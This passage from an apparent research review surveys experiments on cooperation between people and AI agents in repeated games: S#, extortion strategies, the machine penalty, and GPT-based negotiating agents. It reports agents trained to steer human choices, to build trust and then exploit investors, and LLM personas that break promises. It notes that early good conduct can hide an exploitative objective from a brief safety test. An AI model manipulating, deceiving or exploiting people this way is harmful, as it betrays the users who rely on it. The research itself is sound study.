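3. It keeps an aspiration level, α, which is the payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It sets aside every expert whose best expected payoff is below α.
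4. Among the remaining experts, it looks for those that fit the partner's last proposal. If none fits, it ignores the proposal.
5. It picks one of these experts by a rule that accepts any good enough result, and follows it for m rounds. Meanwhile it sends messages that match what the expert is doing.
6. It then moves the aspiration level towards R, the average payoff from those rounds: α ← λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R, where λ is between 0 and 1.

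In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one possible bargain is constant mutual cooperation, worth 3 points a round to each player. In another, the players alternate between mutual cooperation and a round in which only the partner cooperates, so S# averages 4 points and the partner 1.5. The partner still does better than the 1 point from mutual defection, so when S# punishes departures from this bargain, the partner's best reply is to accept it. S# can therefore use a strategy close to extortion.

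The aspiration level, α, determines whether it stays there. Suppose α starts at 4 and each update gives the old value 80 per cent of the weight. Only the unequal bargain then meets the aspiration. If the partner refuses it and both players defect, R is 1, so α falls to 3.4 and then to 2.92, and the equal bargain then meets it too. If the partner accepts the unequal bargain, α stays at 4. A partner who resists can therefore get better terms within the same game, which is impossible against the fixed extortioner described by Press and Dyson.

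The messages come from a fixed list of 19 phrases. An expert that punishes first announces its plan and makes a threat. It then sends praise if the partner follows the plan and a complaint if not. During a punishment, it sends phrases expressing pleasure at the partner's losses, and afterwards a message of forgiveness. S# gives less weight to messages from a partner who breaks their own proposals, because that partner could otherwise keep promising to cooperate and defect each time. It also stops sending messages when the partner repeatedly ignores its plans.

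### What talking achieved

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies with a total of 220 people and 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and a game that rewards taking turns, through a screen that hid whether their partner was a person or S#. In some conditions, both players could send messages from the fixed list before each round.

Without messages, cooperation was rare both between two people and between a person and S#. With messages, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation doubled for both kinds of pair. S# was therefore about as good a partner for people as another person. Two copies of S# cooperated more often than either kind of pair, and even without messages they cooperated about as often as pairs that included a person did with messages.

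Crandall and colleagues trace this difference to two human habits. Many people broke off an established pattern of cooperation, which nearly always left them worse off, and a sizeable share broke promises. S# derives its messages from the strategy it is about to follow, so its actions usually match them. The researchers estimate that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S#. This estimate assumes that the rest of their behaviour would have stayed the same, which is doubtful because a player who expects honesty may respond differently to a promise.

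S# sent more threats and expressions of hate than people did, and less praise. But participants rated its intelligence, the clarity of its intentions and the usefulness of its messages about as highly as those of human partners, and they thought it was a person about as often as they thought human partners were. The study detected no difference on these measures, but it had only 36 pairings of each kind that included a person, so it could have missed moderate differences.

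The published measure of success for S# was how often the pair reached the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. In the final study, a player's payoff correlated strongly with this measure (0.91), which suggests that players mostly did well by cooperating rather than by exploiting someone. But a correlation over all players does not show whether S# gained at people's expense in the rounds where the pair did not reach that solution.

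The approach also worked in a game where cooperation takes several moves. In the Block Game, two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three, and score points for valid sets. They can split the blocks evenly for 18 points each, but they average 25 if they alternate who collects the best set from round to round, which gives one player 40 and the other 10. Spelling out such a plan move by move would be clumsy, so the program sent phrases such as "Let's cooperate" and left the person to work out the details. An early version, which did not respond to messages, earned substantially more with people when it could send them than when it could not.

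People played only five different games with S#. They knew all the payoffs, chose their messages from a fixed list of phrases and did not know when they were talking to a machine. Later experiments suggest that this last condition matters a good deal.

### People facing an extortioner

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested how people respond to a program that, unlike S#, cannot abandon an unequal bargain. Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a program using one of four fixed strategies. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned 50 cents and the cooperator nothing. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each, and two defectors 10 cents each. The instructions did not specify whether the partner was a person or a computer.

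Two of the strategies were extortionate and the other two were generous. The stronger extortionate strategy was designed to gain three times as much as its partner over the mutual-defection payoff, as in the worked example above. A generous strategy also makes cooperation the partner's best reply, but it takes the larger share of the loss when the pair falls short of full cooperation.

The two strong versions gave people similar financial incentives to cooperate. In a long game, a person who switches from always defecting to always cooperating gains about 9 cents a round with the extortioner and about 8 with the generous program. If people had maximized their earnings, they would have cooperated fully with both programs, and the extortioner would have earned more.

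| Strategy of the program | Program's expected earnings if the person always cooperates | Program's actual earnings | Person's actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 37 | 19 | 13 |
| Strong generosity | 30 | 24 | 28 |

The figures are euro cents per round. The extortioner beat its human partners, as it must in theory, but earned less than the generous program. The milder versions showed the same pattern, with extortion earning 21 cents and generosity 24. People cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds with extortioners and 68 per cent with generous programs. With the generous programs, their cooperation rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. With the extortioners, it rose only from 30 to 40 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortion never cooperated.

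Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal as costly punishment. A person who cooperated ten percentage points less with the strong extortioner lost about 1.1 cents a round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

Simple reciprocity could explain much of the same behaviour. People cooperated 81 per cent of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22 per cent after it had defected. The extortioners defected in the first round and always defected after mutual defection, so a person who copied the partner's last move would soon be stuck in mutual defection, whether or not they wanted to punish the partner. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed the data and found that learning to raise one's own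 payoff was not enough to explain how people behaved when payoff and fairness conflicted. This is evidence against a purely selfish account, but it does not show whether people cared about fairness or reciprocated out of habit.

### When people give in

The refusals did not occur in every setting. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* tested the two strong strategies with 256 students, varying whether the game lasted 60 or 500 rounds and whether the students knew that their partner was a computer. When the students did not know, generosity again earned more than extortion, in both the short and the long games. When they did know, the two strategies earned about the same in the short games.

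The extortionate program outscored the generous one only when the game was long and the students knew they were playing with a computer. It then averaged 2.94 points a round, against 2.26 for the generous program. Students facing extortion cooperated in 56 per cent of the first hundred rounds and 76 per cent of the last hundred. In the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13 points, more than the 3 it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

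These scores are the program's. Each strategy fixes the relation between the two players' payoffs, which implies that people averaged about 1.65 points with the extortioner and 2.75 with the generous program. The people facing the extortioner look more rational because they stopped refusing money, but they earned much less than those facing the generous program.

A long game and disclosure may work together for two reasons. Both strategies involve chance, so people may need hundreds of rounds to discover that cooperating earns them more. They may also feel less need to teach a lesson to a computer than to another person. Neither condition was enough alone, since people did not give in over 500 rounds when they weren't told that their partner was a computer, or over 60 rounds when they were.

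In experiments between people, the success of extortion also seems to depend on what the victim can do about it. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one treatment allowed a privileged player to replace a partner. Of the 29 players in that position, 13 became extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for the others, while their partners earned 16.1. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort one another but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation.

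Refusing to cooperate with extortioners also fails to change their behavior when they have another source of reward. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes 49-round games in which players could earn a 10-euro bonus for being more competitive. Extortionate players earned less than generous ones in the game because their partners often defected in response, but the bonus more than made up for it. The extortionate players did not become more cooperative over time. A company whose agent earns money from something other than the interaction could be similarly indifferent to its customers' refusals.

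### Training a program on a model of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs to exploit the way people choose, whereas an extortioner applies one formula to every partner. Training directly on people would have taken too many rounds, so they trained the programs on a model of human choices.

1. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice.
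2. They froze this network and trained a reinforcement-learning agent to steer it, rewarding the agent whenever the network did what the researchers wanted.
3. They put the agent in front of new people. In two of the three tasks, the network followed each person's choices, and the agent used the network's internal state to decide what to do next.

The second step resembles how Weis and colleagues produced extortion in simulation, by training an agent against a frozen partner. Here the frozen partner stood in for people.

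In the first task, people chose between two squares over many trials. Before each choice, the agent decided which squares would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so people had no overall reason to prefer either. The agent aimed to make people pick one particular square, and the 157 participants picked it 70 per cent of the time. It did this mainly by placing rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them.

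The tactics were specific to people. An agent trained to steer Q-learners obtained 73 per cent from them but 58 per cent from the model of human choice. The agent trained on the human model obtained 55 per cent from Q-learners. In a mixed population, tests with machine partners could therefore fail to show how well an agent can steer people.

In the second task, people had to press a key at a common signal and hold back at a rare one. The agent had little influence, since it could only choose when the rare signals appeared and did not see how the person responded. Its schedule raised the average number of errors slightly, from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials.

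### One method, two objectives

In the third task, which involved cooperation, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of them with the agent. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the agent decided how much to return. If the person invests everything and the agent returns half of the tripled sum, each ends the round with 30 units. If the agent instead returns nothing, it has 60 and the person has none. If the person invests nothing, they keep 20 and the agent gets nothing.

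Dezfouli and colleagues trained two agents on the same model of human investors. The first was trained to earn as much as possible and played with 209 people. The second was trained to make the two players' total earnings equal and played with 155 people. The first agent earned significantly more than either the second agent or a program that repaid at random. The second left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings than either the first agent or the random program.

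The profit-seeking agent repaid generously until people invested more, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The equalising agent repaid more overall, and people invested more as the game went on. The game triples each investment, so these larger investments also raised the pair's joint earnings.

An investor would have had trouble telling the agents apart early on, because the equalising agent also began with large repayments to build trust when investments were low. Good conduct in the first few rounds is therefore poor evidence of an agent's objective, and a safety test that stops before the agent has anything worth taking may miss the exploitation.

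An agent that seeks only equal payoffs can also settle for low ones. If the person invests 5 units and the agent returns nothing, each ends the round with 15, which is as equal as 30 each. McAvoy and colleagues simulated a learner that avoids this problem by seeking equal payoffs when the gap between them is large and a higher joint total when it is small. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6 per cent of runs. When one of the two used the combined objective, most pairs reached mutual cooperation. They did not test this learner with people.

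Later work has followed up the findings on manipulation more than those on cooperation. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) models the two-choice and key-pressing tasks with much smaller networks, which are easier to interpret. George and colleagues found that people's behaviour before the manipulation predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60 between the baseline measure and susceptibility. About 36 per cent of people resisted. They propose auditing reward systems by fitting such a network to users' behaviour and flagging users whose responses drift outside the normal range. Such an audit could detect that people are being steered, but a separate test would be needed to find out whether the steering leaves them worse off. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) adapts the two-choice task and the trust game to test language models instead of people.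 Neither paper replicates the trust game with human investors.

### When profit favours cooperation

A program trained to maximize its own earnings does not always exploit people. Blonski and colleagues also used a record of human play in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to build an imitator, which picked a past participant at random and copied what that person had done in similar situations. In this game, players earned 90 points each for mutual cooperation and 40 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 120 and the cooperator got nothing. They then trained a second program to earn as much as possible against the imitator and paired it with new people, who knew what kind of program it was.

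| Chance of another round | Two people, average each | Person with the profit-maximising program | The program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 57 | 37 | 47 |
| 0.55 | 61 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.85 | 70 | 87 | 56 |

In the two shorter games, the program never opened with cooperation and earned more than its human partners. Together they earned 84 and 83 points a round, compared with 114 and 123 when two people played each other. In the longest game, the program always opened with cooperation. Combined earnings were 143 points, compared with 139 for two people, but the people playing the program got most of the benefit. They opened with cooperation in only about 57 per cent of these games, and on average they took advantage of the program.

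The program had learned from games in which people believed they were playing one another, so its training data could not show how they would treat a machine. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their method, because a model trained on ordinary behaviour may predict badly once an agent pushes people into situations absent from the training data. Their agents steered real people slightly less well than they steered the model.

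In the trust game, changing the objective was enough to make an agent share with people instead of taking from them. In the experiment of Blonski and colleagues, a longer game had the same effect without a change of objective. Training on human behaviour made both outcomes possible. A developer who sees a profit-maximising agent cooperate with regular customers therefore has little reason to expect it to treat a one-time customer the same way.

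## Experiments in which people know their partner is a machine

People cooperated with S# as often as with one another, but they weren't told when their partner was a program. People who know they are playing with a machine often cooperate less, and the remedy for this machine penalty depends on its cause. A record of good behaviour should reassure people who expect machines to defect, but a reputation for kindness could make the penalty worse if people expect machines to cooperate and feel free to take advantage of them.

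### Expecting cooperation but not returning it

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested both explanations in nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Each participant played one game once, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent, and predicted what the partner would do. Playing once ruled out retaliation and reputation. The researchers set the agent to cooperate as often as people had in the same game. In the first four experiments, they described it as being developed to reason similarly to humans.

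In their Trust game, the first mover can stop, which gives each player 30 points, or cooperate. If the first mover cooperates, the second mover chooses either 70 points for each player or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first mover. In the other three games below, both players move at the same time.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
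|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first mover | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second mover | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

First movers in the Trust game relied on the AI as readily as on a person. But among second movers, who already knew that their partner had cooperated, two-thirds took all 100 points when the partner was an AI, compared with a quarter when it was a person. They had expected both kinds of partner to cooperate, so mistrust can't explain the difference. People also cooperated less with the AI in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, by 13 percentage points in each, but this evidence is weaker because each gap is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

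The Stag Hunt tested whether people simply like to beat machines. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 points instead of 100, and the cooperator gets nothing. Someone who mainly wanted to outscore their partner would accept that loss. People took advantage of the AI when doing so earned them more points, but few accepted a loss to beat it, and the difference between human and AI partners was small enough to be due to chance.

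A first mover in the Trust game may cooperate out of self-interest, so Karpus and colleagues designed a further game in which the partner's cooperation could only be a kindness. The partner could keep a safe payoff or, with nothing extra to gain, let the participant decide the final split. The participant could then share four stars equally or take them all. When the partner was a person, 43 per cent of participants shared, compared with 22 per cent when the partner was the AI. People who took everything reported much less guilt when they had taken it from the AI.

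A meta-analysis suggests that the penalty depends heavily on what people are deciding. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies in which the artificial and human partners performed equally well. It expressed each difference in standard deviations, so −0.5 means the average response to a machine was half a standard deviation lower than the response to a human.

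| Type of response | Difference with a machine | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | 9 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | −0.38 | 8 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | 13 |
| Behaviour that relies on the partner | −0.02 | 18 |

The last two differences are not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the same scale, the gap in the Karpus experiments is about −0.9 for second movers in the Trust game and −0.27 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

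These results fit together if people treat machines differently mainly when deciding how much to give. A second mover in the Trust game only decides how to divide the points, without having to predict what the partner will do. In a game with simultaneous moves, the player must also predict the partner's choice, and people made similar predictions for machines and humans. But the meta-analysis has only nine studies of prosocial behaviour, and its category of strategic choices covers economic games in general, so neither figure measures the penalty in social dilemmas alone.

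### The cost of disclosure

A label might matter less once people have seen how a partner behaves. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues separated the effect of the label from that of the behaviour. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, without exchanging messages, against either another person or S++, the algorithm on which S# was built. They told about half of each group the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite.

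People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with S++ and 41 per cent with another person. But those who believed their partner was a program cooperated less, whether or not it was one. Disclosing that S++ was a program reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points, more than its advantage over human partners. What people were told about their partner had no detectable effect in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whether the partner had cooperated or defected.

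The effect persisted over fifty rounds. By the end, people who knew S++ was a program cooperated with it about as much as people cooperated with each other, but only because cooperation between people had declined. The researchers told another 190 people that the data suggested they would do better to treat the program as a human, but these people behaved much like those who had received no advice.

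The penalty also made the program's aspiration level, which starts at the payoff from mutual cooperation, fall further when people knew they were playing a machine. A lower level makes S++ less likely to attempt mutual cooperation, so an agent that learns from people who exploit it may treat the next person worse.

### Guilt in the United States and Japan

The participants in the 2021 experiments lived in the United States. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions, and compared the results with the American data.

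| | With a person | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second mover, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust, second mover, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people in Japan would also exploit the AI more than they exploited humans. They found no significant difference and concluded that the effect is absent there. This conclusion is too strong, because a 10-point gap in the Trust game could be a real penalty that the sample was too small to confirm. The data better support the claim that the penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States. This difference was significant in the Trust game and in the two games combined, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone.

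Participants also rated their feelings after the game on a scale from 0 to 6. Among those who had defected against a cooperative AI, guilt averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Guilt may restrain people in Japan from exploiting machines, but participants gave these ratings after choosing, so the averages exclude anyone whom guilt had stopped from defecting. The researchers also had no prior hypothesis about emotions, so the connection remains an idea for further experiments to test.

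### When a model decides for someone else

People may feel little guilt about exploiting an AI because they assume that nobody gets hurt. Karpus and colleagues partly tested this explanation in 2021 by telling some participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. These participants still exploited the AI in the Trust game, but they may have felt less guilt about hurting an institution than they would about hurting a particular person.

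In the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five games online. An early version of ChatGPT made some of the decisions on behalf of a participant, who received the resulting payoff. In most treatments, the partner made two choices, one for when the participant decided and one for when ChatGPT did.

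| Partner's decision | When the person decides | When ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the other player | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Offer in the Ultimatum Game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

The penalty therefore appears even when a real person bears the loss. Partners responded about equally badly whether the other player had chosen to delegate or a random draw had given the decision to ChatGPT, so resentment at the other player's choice to delegate is unlikely to be the reason. The researchers also personalised ChatGPT by adding to its prompt participants' answers to seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism. Partners thought that this made the model's decisions match the person's more closely, but they treated the model no better.

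ChatGPT always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This raised the two players' average payoff, but most of the benefit went to the partner. An agent that always cooperates fails the condition of not being easy to exploit, and its owner bears the loss.

Unlike the participants in the Karpus experiments, these people also expected less of the machine, rating it as less trustworthy and less cooperative than a human. Their choices fit those ratings. In the Stag Hunt, someone who expects a partner to cooperate earns more by cooperating too, so lower cooperation is a sign of mistrust. The drop in trust among first movers is another. The two teams described their machines differently, which may have affected what people expected. Dvorak and colleagues also asked for the two choices side by side, which may have encouraged people to make them different. No experiment has tested either possibility.

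In another condition, partners could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT had decided. They behaved as if they were dealing with a person, although they expected others to delegate. People also delegated slightly more often when they could hide it (41 per cent of decisions, compared with 38 per cent), so owners of agents may be tempted to conceal them. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might accept concealment to improve cooperation, but would have to agree to it in advance as a general policy, because an agent that asked permission to pass as human would reveal itself. Karpus and colleagues warned in 2021 that concealment could backfire if people who are unsure about their partners start to treat other humans worse. Dvorak and colleagues saw no sign of this, but their experiment gave no feedback, so participants could not find out that they had been dealing with a machine.

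Dvorak and colleagues would keep disclosure and add measures that increase public trust, such as independent testing of the models. These measures could help where people defect because they expect the machine to defect, but they would do little to change the behavior of second movers in the Trust game, who already knew that the machine had cooperated.

### Selfish, cooperative and fair agents

The experiments above did not let people talk to the machine. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) did allow this in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Players had a new partner each round, so they could not reward or punish a partner in a later round. Before choosing, each player sent two messages in their own words.

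The artificial partners ran on GPT-4, and each had one of three personas. The cooperative agent aimed to help its partner, while the selfish agent aimed to maximise its own payoff. The fair agent balanced its own interest against the common interest, giving slightly more weight to its own. The prompts instructed all three to consider the possible outcomes and write persuasive messages, but did not specify which move to make or whether to keep agreements.

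Students who knew they were playing with machines cooperated with fair agents about as much as other students did with one another. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents and about one standard deviation less with selfish ones. Students apparently took advantage of the cooperative agents, even though these agents always kept their word and students rated them as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners.

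The fair agents reached more agreements to cooperate than human pairs did. But students felt less bound by a promise to a machine, and they broke more of their agreements with fair agents than with other students, though fewer than with the other two kinds of agent. The extra agreements and the extra broken ones roughly cancelled out, so overall cooperation was similar to that between human pairs.

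The comparison also mixes the effect of the machine label with the effect of the partner's behaviour. Human partners sometimes defect, whereas the cooperative agents never did, and no group faced an always-cooperative partner described as human. Students might have exploited such a partner too. The main results were the same when the researchers said only that partners were "intelligent machines or humans", which suggests that the agents' behaviour mattered at least as much as the label.

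### Broken promises

Cooperative agents broke none of their promises, fair agents broke some and selfish agents broke many. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to the data from all three types, relating people's cooperation to how often the agents broke promises. According to the published coefficients, cooperation rises until agents break about 18 per cent of their promises, then falls.

This correlation probably reflects differences between the personas more than the effect of broken promises. The researchers assigned personas at random, but not rates of promise-breaking. The cooperative agents never broke promises, so the rising part of the curve mostly compares them with fair agents, which also wrote different messages and reached more agreements. People's defections may also have led agents to break promises, because the agents considered past outcomes before moving. To find out whether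 broken promises increase cooperation, researchers would have to keep an agent's persona and messages the same and randomly vary how often it breaks its word. They would also need a fair agent that never breaks its word.

Wang and colleagues interpret the fair agents' conduct as strong reciprocity, the human tendency to cooperate but to stop cooperating with those who do not. Strong reciprocity is a poor description of a first encounter with simultaneous moves, where the agent cannot yet know what its partner will do. According to the people who coded the agents' written reasoning, fair agents broke promises mainly to avoid risk or an unequal result. When an agent broke its promise, a student who kept the agreement received the worst payoff in the game because the agent feared what the student might do.

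A designer who wanted an agent that doesn't exploit people could not accept this. A person who occasionally breaks a promise affects a few acquaintances, while a deployed agent that does so affects a share of everyone it deals with. People who learned this would have less reason to believe any of its promises, including the ones it meant to keep. The fair persona may be useful mainly because its cooperation is conditional, and an agent can be open about that. It could decline to promise when it doubts its partner or, if the two will meet again, say in advance how it will respond to a defection.

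### One conversation before a repeated game

The experiment by Anwar and Georgalos shows how well an agent that mostly behaves this way can do with people. Their 234 participants played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma introduced in the first section. Three groups knowingly played with GPT-5.2, which started afresh in each of the seven games. Members of a fourth group played with one another.

| Partner and opportunity to talk | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
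|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no talk | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, a chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person, a chat before every round | 76% |

A single conversation produced nearly all of the improvement. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, people playing with one another gained a further 11 points from talking before every round. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people need the extra conversations to repair broken cooperation, whereas with GPT-5.2 there was little to repair. The model opened with cooperation in at least about 90% of games in every condition, and when cooperation broke down, the person had nearly always defected first.

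When people could chat before every round, they cooperated 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. The gap was at the edge of statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. So there was no machine penalty when people could talk, but it is less clear that talking removed one, because no group played other people without talking. The groups also differed in other ways. The two that chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham, and people had 120 seconds to chat with the model but only 40 with each other. Anwar and Georgalos see no reason to expect the change of laboratory to matter, but both the effect of talk and the comparison with human partners depend on that assumption.

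People also seemed to follow different strategies with the two kinds of partner. With a chat before every round, the most common strategy toward a person was tit-for-tat, which fitted 40 per cent of participants. Toward GPT-5.2, it fitted none, and unconditional cooperation was the most common, at 40 per cent. This is only weak evidence that people trusted the machine more than a person, because the two strategies look identical until someone defects, and fewer than one in six of these rounds with GPT-5.2 came after a defection.

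Without talk, people did much worse. The play of about 40 per cent fitted a strategy of permanent defection, although GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating. The model retaliated, often until the end of the game, which left the defector with 17 points a round instead of 30. Experience seems to have helped, as the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34 per cent in the first three games to 52 per cent in the last three.

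Anwar and Georgalos report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only half the time. These figures combine the people's messages with GPT-5.2's. When players chatted before every round, people made only about 14 of some 560 threats, so the unfulfilled ones were mostly the model's. GPT-5.2 was thus more lenient than it had threatened to be when it could talk again before the next move. Without talk it was severe, which protects it from exploitation but can also trap a person who defects once by mistake.

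### Comparing the designs

The experiments differ in whether people met a partner again, whether they could talk, and what the machine did.

| Experiment | Meetings with one partner | Talk | Machine's behaviour | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpus and colleagues, United States | One | No | Matched to people's | Yes |
| Karpus and colleagues, Japan | One | No | Matched to people's | Not significant |
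| Dvorak and colleagues, Prisoner's Dilemma | One | No | Always cooperated | Yes |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | 50 or more | No | Learned during the game | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, cooperative agent | One | Yes | Always cooperated | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, fair agent | One | Yes | Mostly cooperated | Not significant |
| Anwar and Georgalos | About five | Yes | Opened with cooperation, then reciprocated | None found |

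Neither talk nor repetition is enough on its own. Students talked with the cooperative agents and still took advantage of them, and the penalty lasted through 50 rounds with S++. The best result came from an agent that could talk, would meet the person again and punished defection. In a single meeting, someone who breaks a promise keeps the gain. With an agent like this one, conversation can create goodwill and also show people that cooperation will earn them more, which is true only if the agent responds to what they do.

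This account is a conjecture, since no experiment has varied talk, repetition and the agent's strategy together. The studies also differed in their models, which ranged from early ChatGPT to GPT-5.2, and in their participants' countries. The fair agents do not fit the pattern, because they did well with strangers they would never meet again.

A model's instructions also affect how it plays. Wang and colleagues got three very different partners from one model by changing its persona. Recent models told to maximise their own points nearly always defected in the single-round games of Tewolde and colleagues. The high cooperation with GPT-5.2 was found with one model and one prompt, so a seller who told the same model to get the best possible price might see a different result.

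### What explains the penalty

The experiments have tested several explanations for the penalty. A wish to beat machines does not account for it, given the results of the Stag Hunt. Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to either, as Dvorak and colleagues found that people who had used ChatGPT before reacted just as badly to it. In 2021, Karpus and colleagues found no support for the idea that people decide more deliberately with machines and more intuitively with humans. They also argued that people do not simply treat machines as outsiders, because people usually cooperate less with outsiders when they expect less cooperation from them. Mistrust was absent in the American experiments but present in those of Dvorak and colleagues, who consider it the most natural explanation of their results, though they could not identify the mechanism.

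The explanations that remain are mostly conjecture. One is that people mind inequality less when their partner is a machine. This would explain why they keep more for themselves, and participants told Dvorak and colleagues that they cared less about equality when ChatGPT decided. But people who did not mind inequality at all would also accept worse offers from a machine. In the Ultimatum Game, participants demanded slightly more from ChatGPT than from a person (4.17 points out of 10, compared with 4.12), so the explanation, if it is right, applies only to inequality in a person's own favour.

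Another conjecture is that people can respond to a machine's cooperation without feeling that they owe it anything. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) read the findings as evidence of this in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*. A possible reason, suggested by Karpus and colleagues in 2021, is that people may see another person's cooperation as a sacrifice that deserves one in return, but see a cooperating machine as only a program doing what its designers built it to do. This fits the low guilt in the United States and how often people broke promises to the agents of Wang and colleagues, but nobody has manipulated the sense of obligation to test whether cooperation changes with it.

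Beliefs about what other people do may also matter. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the best predictor of a student's cooperation was the student's estimate of how many others had cooperated. But students gave these estimates after playing, and people who have just cooperated may assume that others did the same.

If weak obligation is the main cause, a designer will gain little by making an agent seem kinder. Giving people a practical reason to cooperate, such as the prospect of meeting the agent again, would help more. Rewards and punishments also provide such a reason, and Yasseri and colleagues cite experiments in which these reduced the bias against partners people believed were machines.

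## Models and experiments on groups of people and machines

In most experiments with people so far, one person dealt with one partner at a time. In a larger mixed population, people can also copy one another, follow the group or choose whom to deal with. Researchers use evolutionary models to explore how machines might change cooperation in such a population over a long time, and experiments to see what small groups do over ten or twenty rounds.

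### Replicator dynamics in one step

Evolutionary models let strategies spread through a population according to how well they pay. In the standard version, replicator dynamics, a strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the average and shrinks when it is below. If x is the share of people who cooperate, f their payoff and m the average payoff among all people, then

rate of change of x = x (f − m).

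Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, added machines with fixed rules to such a population. People and machines meet at random and play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator loses c to give the partner a larger benefit b. Samaritan machines always cooperate. Discriminatory machines cooperate only with cooperators, whom they recognise without error.

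Suppose b is 3, c is 1, machines make up 40 per cent of the population, and half the people cooperate. A person then meets a cooperating person 30 per cent of the time, a defecting person 30 per cent and a machine 40 per cent. If the machines are discriminatory, a cooperator receives 3 points in 70 per cent of encounters and loses 1 point in every encounter, for an average of 1.1. A defector receives 3 points in 30 per cent of encounters, for an average of 0.9. The average among people is 1.0, so the share of cooperators grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, from 50 to about 55 per cent in one unit of time.

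If the machines are Samaritan, the cooperator still averages 1.1, but the defector now averages 2.1. The share of cooperators falls at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If discriminatory agents make up a share α of the population, cooperating yields αb − c more than defecting. Cooperation therefore spreads once their share exceeds c/b, which is a third in this example. With Samaritan agents, the difference is −c regardless of their share.

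### When unconditional cooperation helps

Samaritan agents can still raise cooperation if people copy them. In the model of Booker and colleagues, a person compares payoffs with a randomly chosen member of the population and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

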